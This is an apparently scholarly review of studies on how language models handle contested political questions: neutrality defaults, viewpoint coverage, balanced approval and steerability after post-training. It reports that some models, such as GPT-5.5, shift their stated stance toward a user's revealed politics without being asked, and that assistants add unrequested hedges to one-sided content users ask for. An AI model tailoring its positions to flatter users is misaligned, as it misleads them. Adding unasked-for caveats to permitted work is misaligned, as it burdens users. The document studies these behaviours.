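Timoneda's September 2026 audit measures separately whether a model takes a position and which position it takes, two questions that earlier studies often merged. It used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of them, a simulated user revealed a political view through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In others, the user revealed no political view, so the model's response was its default.

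On abortion, five of the six models almost always declined to take a position by default. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4 never took one with an unknown user, and Grok 4.3 did in 2% of answers. GPT-5.5 took a position 98% of the time, with an average of 6.79 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). On climate change, all six sided with the scientific consensus by default, with averages of at least 9.6 out of 10. That default is also narrow, but few people would want a model to vary its answers on climate change.

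The defaults changed once the user revealed a view. GPT-5.5's average position ranged from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for the most liberal users. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and refused everyone else 97% of the time, though it showed no such difference on Catalan independence. Gemma refused every user. DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the time, but when it did take a position, its average ranged from 0.09 to 8.21 depending on the user.

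Two versions of Grok had similar average scores on abortion, but the averages hid a large difference in how they answered strongly liberal users. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's average with the same users was no higher than 4.7 any of the three times they asked, though it still agreed with conservatives.

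The audit covers only five topics, all in English. Both judge models were also among the systems tested, although the main results held with either judge alone. The audit also cannot show what caused the differences, because training data, written rules and deliberate choices by a developer could all produce the same behavior.

### Is neutrality a narrow default?

A model that is always neutral has a narrow default, in the sense used here. Santurkar and colleagues go further and say that any response to a subjective question, including a refusal, encodes an opinion. Timoneda similarly calls neutrality a position on how to handle political speech. A developer who wants neutrality on abortion and a firm answer on climate change has to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and some people will dispute that decision.

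Neutrality is different from a moderate opinion. "Abortion should be legal in the first trimester" is a position that many people on both sides reject, whereas "Here are the main arguments, and I won't choose between them" doesn't commit the model to any policy. Researchers who code both answers as the center of a scale wrongly record the second as a political view.

"Refusal" is too broad a category for some purposes, because in Timoneda's audit it includes both a bare statement that the system has no opinions and a long account of each side's arguments. Gemma typically gave the long account first and then, under pressure, said that the question had no objective answer. A reader learns a lot about the debate from the long account but almost nothing from the bare statement. How much a reader loses when a model defaults to neutrality therefore depends on the model's perspective coverage and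 steerability.

### Does a narrow default matter if users can override it?

Developers can defend a narrow default as a deliberate choice. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or developers can override. The company acknowledges that these defaults won't suit everyone. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes them as a best guess for when nobody has stated a preference, and says that users can steer even a model's point of view within safety limits. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists an earlier version's rules, including "Assume an objective point of view" and, directly after it, a rule about presenting perspectives from anywhere on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI evidently wants both the narrow default described in the first rule and the steerability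 described in the second.

Anthropic's published approach, as Timoneda describes it, has a similar aim. The company released a test of political even-handedness in November 2025 and published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. The test uses paired prompts that request opposing positions, so it mainly measures whether a model serves both sides equally well when asked. This makes it better evidence about steerability than about the model's default stance.

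The alternative to a narrow default also has drawbacks. A model that matched a population's opinions would give each user one of them at random, so two people with the same question could get opposite advice. Santurkar and colleagues warn against optimizing models to match public opinion. For a single assistant with hundreds of millions of users, a predictable answer that people can change seems better to me than a random one.

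That defense depends on the override working. A model trained on only one side of a question might default to that side and become worse at arguing for the other. The user also has to choose the override. OpenAI says that objectivity should give way only to explicit instructions, so that any shift is visible to the user. Yet GPT-5.5's stance on abortion moved by about 0.8 points for each step along Timoneda's five-step scale of user identity, although no user had asked for a slanted answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

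The main reply to the defense is that most users see only the default. Russo and colleagues note that their measurements assume many replies, whereas people often receive just one. People who don't know that a model could answer differently have little reason to ask for another answer. Timoneda adds that users can't see how the system treats anyone else, so a person who gets a refusal can't tell that someone with different politics got an answer. The default may also influence what people think, since experiments Timoneda cites found that conversations with AI systems can change political attitudes and candidate preferences.

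The strength of this reply depends partly on how often people ask for another view, which these studies don't measure. Russo and colleagues sampled the models directly, and Timoneda's simulated users pressed for a direct answer but never asked for the opposing case. Logs of real conversations would be better evidence, because researchers could count how many users who begin with a contested question go on to ask for a different perspective.

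The audit suggests that not everyone sees the same default. Users who mention their politics may get a different answer without asking for one, and it tends to be closer to what they already believe. A strongly liberal user of GPT-5.5 gets a more liberal answer on abortion than a user whose politics the model doesn't know, and so is less likely to see the opposing view. A one-sided default does the most harm to users who never ask for other views, while a neutral default that sets out the arguments on each side at least shows them what they could have asked for.

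## How much of the range of reasonable views does a model's answer cover?

A neutral answer that lays out the arguments helps a reader find only the views it includes. To measure how many of the reasonable views an answer covers, researchers need a list of them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues let members of the public draw up that list for their benchmark, OvertonBench.

### How OvertonBench works

The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and asked each of them three questions from a pool of 60. Fifteen questions were about political topics like gun control and mass deportation, and came from Westwood and colleagues' earlier study of political bias, Model Slant. The other 45 were about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft and whether children should look after their parents in old age. About 60 people answered each question.

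Participants first wrote a short statement of their own view. They then read answers from eight models, rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective, and voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants. The earliest participants had few statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some starting statements. A language model wrote the ones for the 45 everyday questions.

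An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online tool for mapping opinion in large groups, puts people who voted alike into the same cluster, and each cluster counts as one view. The algorithm found three clusters on transgender rights and 19 on firing government workers. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters, so the clusters reflect disagreement, although neighboring ones overlap.

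An answer covers a view if the people in that cluster give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". A model's score is then

OvertonScore = (1/n) Σ cᵢ / kᵢ

where n is the number of questions, kᵢ is the number of views on question i, and cᵢ is the number of those views that the model's answer covers. In their formal definition, Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead require that a majority of a view's holders feel represented, and the two rules can disagree. If five people rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4 and the view counts as missing.

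The algorithm found six views on gun control. One, held by about 61% of participants, is that gun laws should be stricter to reduce violence. Another, held by about 5%, accepts some regulation but affirms Second Amendment rights. An answer that covers only these two views has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it gives a score of about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these same scores on this question, while the other seven models covered none of the six views.

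### What the models scored

The average score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.39. Scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, and only Gemma's differed significantly from the average. Every model scored lower on the political questions than on the everyday ones, with averages of about 0.28 and 0.43. DeepSeek V3 ranked first on the everyday questions and last on the political ones, where o4-mini came first.

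If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687. A reader who consulted all eight would find many views that any single model leaves out, but would still miss nearly a third. The pooled score may be too high, because a view held by only one or two participants gets eight chances at a high rating. Pooling also helps less when the models are similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that people's preferences vary much more than answers do across many leading models.

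Some of the missing views are common. When each view was weighted by the number of people who hold it, the average score was 0.48. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question would have scored 0.524, better than every real model except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach in a large cluster than in a cluster of one, where only one person has to be satisfied.

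On universal basic income, three of the models covered only one of six views, and it belonged to 1.7% of participants, which is one person in a group of about 60. The definition that Sorensen and colleagues proposed requires "significant swaths" of the population, and one participant is too few to meet it. The unweighted score can therefore mislead. By that score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on the death penalty, where it covered two of nine views, than on gay conversion therapy, where it covered two of 13. But only 3% of participants held the two death-penalty views, while 82% held the two on conversion therapy.

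All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. To test newer ones without recruiting more people, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings from their written statement and their ratings of other answers. For the original models, the ranking based on predicted ratings correlated at 0.88 with the ranking based on human ratings, though the predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet too high, at 0.33 instead of 0.23. On the political questions, the predicted ratings gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 a score of 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro a score of 0.19, the lowest of eleven models. Newer models, at least up to late 2025, did not reliably cover more of the range of views.

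A model can also mention every topic in a debate and still leave out most of the views. In the book-review study by Majer and colleagues, the best model raised nearly all the topics that human reviewers did, but every model covered a much smaller share of the reviewers' perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that individual reviewers made. Similarly, an answer about immigration could mention wages, culture and housing without stating a position that anyone would recognize as their own.

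OvertonBench poses its questions without saying anything about the user, so its scores may overstate the coverage some users get. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's free-form responses into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer included. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. Users who mention their politics may therefore get a narrower range of views as well as a stance closer to their own.

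### Do broader answers look more biased?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with perceived political slant, using ratings from Model Slant in which people judged which party an answer favored. The correlation was −0.41. Negative slant scores mean a lean toward Democrats, and all the models scored below zero, so people tended to see the models with higher coverage as more slanted. o4-mini, which had the highest coverage on the political questions, ranked as the second most slanted model in Model Slant.

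One explanation is that a bland centrist answer seems fair to readers but leaves out most views, while an answer that presents several views gives them more to object to. Another is that Democratic-leaning answers happened to satisfy more of the clusters in this sample, which would produce the same correlation even if neutrality and coverage don't conflict.

The evidence, from seven models and 15 questions, is too limited to choose between them, or even to be confident that there is a relationship. If coverage and slant were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still appear by chance more than a third of the time with seven models. The comparison does show that a model's rank on neutrality is a poor substitute for measuring its coverage.

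### One long answer in place of many short ones

OvertonBench did not test any base models, so its results can't show whether post-training caused the low coverage. Lake and colleagues argue that post-training loses less than the fall in variety suggests. They say a post-trained model combines the useful material that a base model spreads over several answers into one long answer, and leaves out the rest.

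Their main test used 50 questions that asked for advice or information, for example about time management. For each answer from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, they sampled five from the base version. GPT-4 rated whether the chat answer already contained everything in each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. The base answers that added something new tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated information already in the chat answer. If post-training had suppressed useful information, many base answers should have been both new and helpful.

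This is decent evidence for questions of that kind, though only for one small model from 2023. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which keeps a model fairly close to its most likely wording, so five attempts may have missed useful answers that the base model rarely gives.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) seems to point the other way. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ten answers per question from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into 9.3 groups on average, compared with 3.6 for the post-trained version. An informal reading of the base model's answers suggested that they were meaningful and not random text. But the groups are based on shared word pairs, so two phrasings of the same fact can count as different answers. The comparison also doesn't show whether one post-trained answer combines what several base answers say separately, which is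 the point in dispute.

For contested opinions, Lake and colleagues have much weaker evidence. They report the missing-information test only for the 50 advice and information questions. For their 434 controversial questions, they recorded only whether an answer took a side or presented both, not which arguments it included. An answer about immigration that presented wage competition and humanitarian duty would count as "both" even if it never mentioned the view that immigration should be reduced only until there is more housing. On gun control, an answer could present two sides and still leave out four of OvertonBench's six views.

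The change in form seems to extend to politics. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of a model on political prompts. The base version writes partisan text, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing, while the post-trained version begins with a statement that the issue is complex and then lists perspectives. It is still unknown whether such a list includes the views that the base model would have expressed over many attempts.

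Researchers could test this directly by having OvertonBench's participants rate a batch of base-model answers alongside one post-trained answer to the same question. If the batch covered many more views than the single answer, post-training would have removed opinions as well as noise. Lake and colleagues found no sign that post-training systematically suppressed particular viewpoints. But they caution against relying on their results in high-stakes settings, and note that their comparison would miss any views absent from the base model.

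### When answers can't be combined

Lake and colleagues' argument also depends on the kind of text. A survey of arguments can combine the content of several shorter answers, but a short story can't contain all the other stories a model might have written. When a model's stories vary less, readers as a group therefore see a narrower range of stories.

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues measured this kind of coverage on three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Each model produced as many responses as the human sample contained. On average, the models covered 35% of the human responses on the rope task, 39% on the word task and 47% on the fan fiction task. A second group of people of the same size covered about 89% on each task.

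The models did worst with unusual responses. People also found it harder to match one another's rarer ideas, but the gap between models and people widened as the ideas became rarer. The fan fiction that models matched tended to have familiar characters, places and dialogue, while the passages they missed were more likely to have sentence fragments and characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Pooling the models' outputs increased coverage by diminishing amounts, and the combined pool still covered less than the second human group did.

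Part of the fan fiction gap may come from the setup, since the human authors were writing for a fan community and the models were responding to a one-line request. The method can also match passages that are only loosely alike. Human annotators and judge models found the events clearly similar in only 32% of the matched pairs they checked.

Yang and colleagues tested no base models, and none of their tasks asked for opinions. Their findings are most relevant to cases where a model writes one view at a time, such as speeches, letters to a newspaper or simulated survey responses. Models may miss unusual opinions in these cases too, although in OvertonBench they favored popular views only weakly, with a correlation of 0.25 between the size of a cluster and how well its members felt represented.

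### Approval from both sides

An answer to a contested question can also be judged by whether people on both sides approve of it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted the prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged, and collected default answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write three other answers to each prompt. Two argued for opposite sides, and the third was a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs.

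Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated one answer, without knowing which model wrote it. On the approval scale, 0 means strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", 0.75 means agreement and 1 means strong agreement. The table gives some of the average ratings.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
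| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer scored only about six points lower with each side than an answer that favored that side. On some issues the gap was much larger, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these large gaps to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

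One proposed definition of neutrality uses each side's approval scores. An answer is excluded if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. By this rule, the balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other type won on more than 15%.

An answer can do well on this test and still have low coverage. In the invented population from earlier, 50% want less immigration, 30% don't, and 20% want less only until there is more housing. An answer with one paragraph for a reduction and one against it might please both sides, and many in the housing group might find it fair. But it leaves out the housing group's view, so its coverage is 2/3. Adding a paragraph for that view would raise coverage to 3/3, but it might lower approval if readers dislike longer answers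 or object to the new argument.

The two studies also set different standards for success. An approval score of 0.68 corresponds to about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the participants had given that rating in response to OvertonBench's question about representation, the balanced answer would have missed the threshold of 4 with both sides, and its coverage would have been zero. The studies asked different questions of different people, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the same answer could look like a success in one study and a failure in the other.

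Readers may not distinguish between an answer that includes their view and an answer they like. Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether the answer included their view, and the responses correlated strongly with approval. If people feel unrepresented partly because they dislike an answer's tone or length, some of the low coverage in OvertonBench reflects that dislike. Asking participants to point to the sentence that states their view would help separate coverage from approval.

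### False balance

The most common objection to covering more views is that some don't deserve the same space as well-supported ones. The measures can reward false balance. One of Lake and colleagues' questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that presented both sides would count toward the shift to Overton pluralism. OvertonBench also measures whether an answer represents the participants' views, but not whether those views are defensible. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can appear more pluralistic just by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports.

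Stray and colleagues reply first by limiting their questions to ones like whether people favor a carbon tax, rather than whether the climate is changing. They also argue that most current controversies involve values, even when they look like disputes about facts, because people differ over which sources to trust.

That reply works for the question but not always for the arguments in the answer. A case for reducing immigration may rest on a claim about crime that the evidence contradicts, and the model then has to repeat the claim, correct it or leave it out. Stray and colleagues expect misleading claims to lose approval from the other side, which would push models toward accuracy. But they also cite research on the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If readers mark down fair arguments as well as misleading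 ones, approval will be a weak check on accuracy. The researchers leave this to future studies.

Critics also worry that repeating a dangerous idea will spread it. Stray and colleagues answer that an idea with enough followers to cause a public controversy is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to turn against democracy. They accept some exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence.

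An answer that included every position would be unreadable, so we still need a way to choose which ones to include. Stray and colleagues suggest that an answer with room for k positions should represent the position of any group that makes up at least 1/k of the population and whose members broadly agree. The housing group, at 20%, is therefore guaranteed a place in an answer with room for five positions, but not in one with room for four, where the threshold is 25%.

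The rule is clear, but it would count a falsehood as reasonable if a quarter of the population believed it. A rule based on evidence would exclude the falsehood, but someone would have to judge the evidence, and on politically charged questions many people would reject that person's judgment. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, either evidence or popularity can make an answer reasonable, so the definition doesn't settle which rule to use. They suggest that models report how well supported each view is, which is a workable compromise, though it makes the answer longer and will probably reduce approval of it somewhat.

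The models tested so far show little sign of false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how three models respond when users voice skepticism about science, and none moved toward presenting both sides. A Llama model about tripled its use of language asserting the scientific consensus, while a Mistral model hardly changed. Similarly, all six assistants in Timoneda's audit sided with the consensus on climate change.

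Readers seldom objected to balance in the survey by Stray and colleagues either. Only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. Those who did dislike a balanced answer complained more often of false balance. One participant rejected the answer on school vouchers, saying that vouchers are simply wrong and there is no other side. But voucher policy has many supporters and opponents, so a complaint of false balance may only mean that the reader feels strongly about the issue.

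## Can a trained model still represent a view it does not give by default?

A reader whose view is missing from a model's answer can ask for it directly. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested how well such requests worked on an earlier generation of models. Each prompt described a person by a demographic and a stance, such as a political liberal who opposes expanding the military, and asked the model for statements that this person would agree with but others might not. The 60 stances, on politics, race and gender, came from Pew surveys. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested stance or its opposite, and its labels closely matched those of human raters.

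Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback took the requested side in 90.3% of their statements, compared with 87.8% for DPO and 81.1% for supervised fine-tuning alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to better instruction-following in general. The gains were larger for stances common among liberals and women than for those common among conservatives and men.

The models that were easier to steer also produced less varied statements for each persona, with variety of meaning up to 58.2% lower. GPT-3.5, which almost always took the requested side, scored 0.186 on this measure, while the larger of the models with only supervised fine-tuning scored 0.535. Steering success is therefore a poor measure of how much of a view a model can express. For example, a model that writes fifty versions of the wage argument for a restrictionist is easy to steer, but its user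 never sees the restrictionist arguments about housing or culture.

A model's default stance was a poor predictor of which stance it was easier to steer toward. Liu and colleagues gave the models the original survey questions and found that each was easier to steer toward the stance it had chosen only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This may be partly because many success rates were close to 100%, where small differences between two stances could easily be noise.

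The researchers acknowledge that differences in training data could explain some of the gap between training methods. The models with reinforcement learning were Meta's Llama 2 chat models, while the others came from the Tülu 2 family and learned from different data. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training as a whole made steering easier or harder.

### When the model has to infer the view

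Sorensen and colleagues (2025) compared the in-context steerability of base and post-trained models, using tasks where the prompt gives examples of a person's answers instead of naming a view. Their collection, Spectrum Suite, has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. They tested a Gemma, a Qwen and a Llama model, each in a base and a post-trained version, and gave the post-trained versions the best of three prompt formats.

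Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7; the published counts omit one comparison. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person prefers, a task close to what developers train assistants on. On eight ordinary ability benchmarks that also put examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so the post-trained models had not become worse at using examples in general.

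Post-training distorted the models' confidence more than it changed their choice of answer. When the Gemma model predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average logarithmic score, for which lower is better, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave to the right answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The score worsened this much because the post-trained model put nearly all its probability on one option, and that option was wrong more than half the time.

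An overconfident model would treat someone who probably wants less immigration as if they certainly did. This matters a great deal if an assistant guesses its users' opinions and adapts to them, but hardly at all if a user has asked for a speech in favor of restricting immigration.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which they did not test. Post-training may give models strong expectations that a few examples can't override, or it may focus too much on tasks with one right answer. Developers may also tune their models too closely to particular benchmarks.

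### Training on one side only

Finished models differ from base models in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause of a loss, so for *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did the training themselves. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite ends, or poles, of one of six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. A question about travel, for instance, tests comfort with uncertainty: one answer favors detailed planning and the other favors deciding along the way.

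For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to choose one pole and another to choose the opposite pole, for twelve copies in all. They held back every question about work and family, and a third of the rest, to test the models on new topics and new questions. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning with a reward model on Llama 3.1.

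The researchers then tested each copy with three kinds of prompt. The default prompt named no perspective. In the steering prompt, they described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. In the recognition prompt, they gave the same description but only asked which of the two answers matched it. A question counted as steerable if the model followed both poles when asked for each separately, and as recognized if it matched both descriptions correctly. A model that guessed would pass about a quarter of the time, while one that always gave the trained answer would never pass.

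The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 on cultural values and of a smaller experiment on political questions from Pew surveys. The default starts at 50% because half of the copies are trained toward one pole and half toward the other.

| Stage | Default on the trained side | Steerable | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values, before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
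| Cultural values, after one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| Cultural values, after recognition retraining | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Political questions, before training | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| Political questions, after one-sided training | 93% | 31% | 33% |
| Political questions, after recognition retraining | 90% | 66% | 64% |

One-sided training on cultural values produced what Dierking and colleagues call default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. It also nearly eliminated steerability, which fell from 88% to 27% after just 48 training steps. When steering failed, the models gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested. On work and family, which were not in the training data, the final defaults were 99% on the trained side and steerability was 1%. The models had evidently learned to favor a value in general, not just how to answer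 particular questions.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers varied β. A higher β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, fully optimized training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring view by

e^(βΔ)

where Δ is the reward gap. If a model starts at 50-50 and the gap is 0.07, the favored view should reach 59% with β at 5 and 97% with β at 50. The measured defaults followed the same general pattern. Models chose the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 5 and on 90% at β = 50, and steerability fell faster at higher values.

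Disagreement in the preference labels did little to stop the model from defaulting to the majority's side. When the researchers reversed the labels on a random quarter of the training questions, the model's default at the strongest setting matched the majority's side 93% of the time, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. With 45% of the labels reversed, it still did so 70% of the time. These figures call for some caution because they record only which of the two answer letters was more likely. In most of the reinforcement learning setups, the two letters together received less than 40% of the model's probability.

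DPO gave the clearest evidence that a model's default can collapse while the model stays steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every setting of β, but its steerability stayed above 80% at the gentlest setting and fell below 25% at the harshest. A developer could therefore train a firm default and keep most of the model's ability to answer from the other side, at least on questions like these.

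### What happens in free-form answers

Choosing between two letters is a narrow test of whether a model can represent a view. Dierking and colleagues also removed the options and had the models explain their position in a few sentences. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as the strongest expression of a given pole. Although the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions, Llama's default written answers moved from 4.00 to 6.09 toward the trained pole.

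Steerability lasted longer in this format. When told to take the view that training opposed, the models averaged 6.28 before training, 5.94 after 48 steps and 5.12 at the end. After 48 steps, written advocacy had barely weakened, while multiple-choice steerability had fallen by more than two-thirds. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers also remained easy to steer through most of its training and became harder to steer only at the last two checkpoints.

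In the free-form results from reinforcement learning, the written defaults moved further at higher values of β, but more pressure did not consistently make the models less steerable. The written answers became harder to steer as training went on at every setting, and the models with weak pressure ended up among the least steerable. At β = 10 the final average was 4.31, close to neutral, while at β = 1000 it was 5.38. Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unknown how much these numbers would vary between runs.

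The political experiment is closer to contested opinion. The researchers found 719 Pew questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree, and trained two copies of a model, one to answer like each group. Steerability fell by 15 percentage points, a much smaller loss than for cultural values, but it was already low before training. Here the model needed to know what each group thinks, whereas the cultural prompts described the requested value. Before this training, the model already leaned liberal, giving the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions by default.

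### Can't or won't?

A model may fail to express a view because it can't identify which answer fits that view, or because it can identify the answer but doesn't give it when instructed. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and designed the recognition prompt to separate them. If a model can match an answer to a description but doesn't give that answer when told to follow the same description, it is a "won't" failure. In the cultural experiments, recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

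The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. In ten of the twelve copies, the default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions. The main exception was the copy trained toward short-term thinking, where that share fell to 35%. Written answers also recovered, with an average steering score of 6.63, although some of the retrained models produced many malformed answers, which the researchers left out.

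Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so the retrained models may have improved partly because they had practiced a closely related task. The researchers do not claim that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability.

Their own figures give further reason for caution. Before training, the Llama models were steerable on 88% of the cultural questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so they must have followed instructions on at least 12% without passing the test. On the political questions, that minimum was 33%. One-sided political training then raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell. If steering depended on the kind of recognition this test measures, the two should not have moved in opposite directions.

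The collapse in recognition may reflect a habit of giving the trained answer to multiple-choice questions, rather than a loss of understanding. After one-sided training on cultural values, the models scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and gave the trained answer even when the prompt asked only which answer matched a description. In their written answers, they could still argue for the opposing view, which they could hardly have done without understanding it. The quick recovery also suggests that training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it.

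The distinction matters to users because they can't tell from a refusal alone what caused it. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) cites work by Kabir and colleagues, who measured how deeply models represent ideology and found that models with shallower representations often refused political requests because they lacked the ability to fulfill them, not because of safety rules. A developer who blamed safety rules for such a refusal might loosen them and find that the model still couldn't fulfill the request.

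### Why the studies seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues found that models with preference training were easier to steer. Sorensen and colleagues found that ordinary post-training often made steering worse, and Dierking and colleagues nearly eliminated steerability with one-sided training. These findings are compatible because the studies differed in their baselines, in how their prompts conveyed the view and in what the training contained.

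Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction. In a separate Spectrum Suite test, base models given only a description of a task produced valid answers less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 70% for the post-trained versions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, left base models out of their persona experiments because, if a base model failed to play a conservative, they could not tell whether it lacked the view or had not followed the instruction. Post-training therefore seems to create much of a model's ability to adopt a view on request. Dierking and colleagues showed that further training could damage this ability in models that already had it.

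The Spectrum Suite tasks don't name the view. Post-training could easily make a model better at expressing a view that the prompt names while making it overconfident about an unnamed one. A developer who tests only requests such as "argue for less immigration" would miss that overconfidence.

The training data also differed. Commercial assistants learn from a broad mixture that includes many requests to write in different voices and for different purposes. Dierking and colleagues repeated a few hundred questions per dimension, always rewarding the same side, and say that their setup is not meant to represent deployed models. A broad mixture would probably protect steerability partly, since a little recognition training restored it. Adding increasing proportions of one-sided political examples to an ordinary training mixture would show how much the mixture protects steerability.

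Available figures suggest that commercial assistants usually comply when asked for one side of a mainstream political question. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5 declined 1% of such requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 3%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 declined 7% to 10%. The models still added hedges or counterarguments to 27% to 42% of their answers. The paper treats these additions as a stylistic choice by the developer, but a user who needs a campaign speech has to delete them.

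Compliance was also not always equal. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini scored about 90% for even-handedness on the same evaluation, while DeepSeek scored 82% and Grok 53%. And a low refusal rate doesn't show that the people who hold a view would recognize it in the model's version.

### When a view becomes a stereotype

Requests that name a group are especially likely to produce caricatures. Liu and colleagues tested this with "incongruous" personas, whose stance is unusual for their demographic. In their illustration, a model asked to write for a political conservative who advocates a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants instead wrote about enforcing immigration laws and securing the borders, the position it associated with conservatives.

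Across all topics, steering success was 9.7% lower for incongruous personas than for typical ones. On politics, it was 92.5% for typical personas and 75.9% for incongruous ones. People with such mixed views are common. In the researchers' analysis of a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

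Models can also exaggerate a trait when they follow an instruction well. Xiao and colleagues gave eight models 1,144 fictional personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had the models take a personality test as each one. They compared personas with high and low levels of a trait using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread within them. Psychologists consider a value of 2 huge. Every model that followed the assigned traits closely had a value above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. The introverts and extraverts these models played were almost perfectly distinguishable because they differed far more than real people do.

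On a set of moral dilemmas, the personas' politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the same models' answers. The most conservative and the most liberal personas often gave the same rating, near the middle of the scale. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these dilemmas, so they could not say how much politics should have mattered. But the contrast suggests that models may exaggerate the effect of an attribute when a question concerns it directly and ignore it when the connection is less obvious.

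After other developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to role-play literary characters, it followed its assigned traits less closely than the original model did. Its simulated population covered 16% of the range of human personalities in the reference sample, down from 47%. This study tested mostly fairly small models and no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

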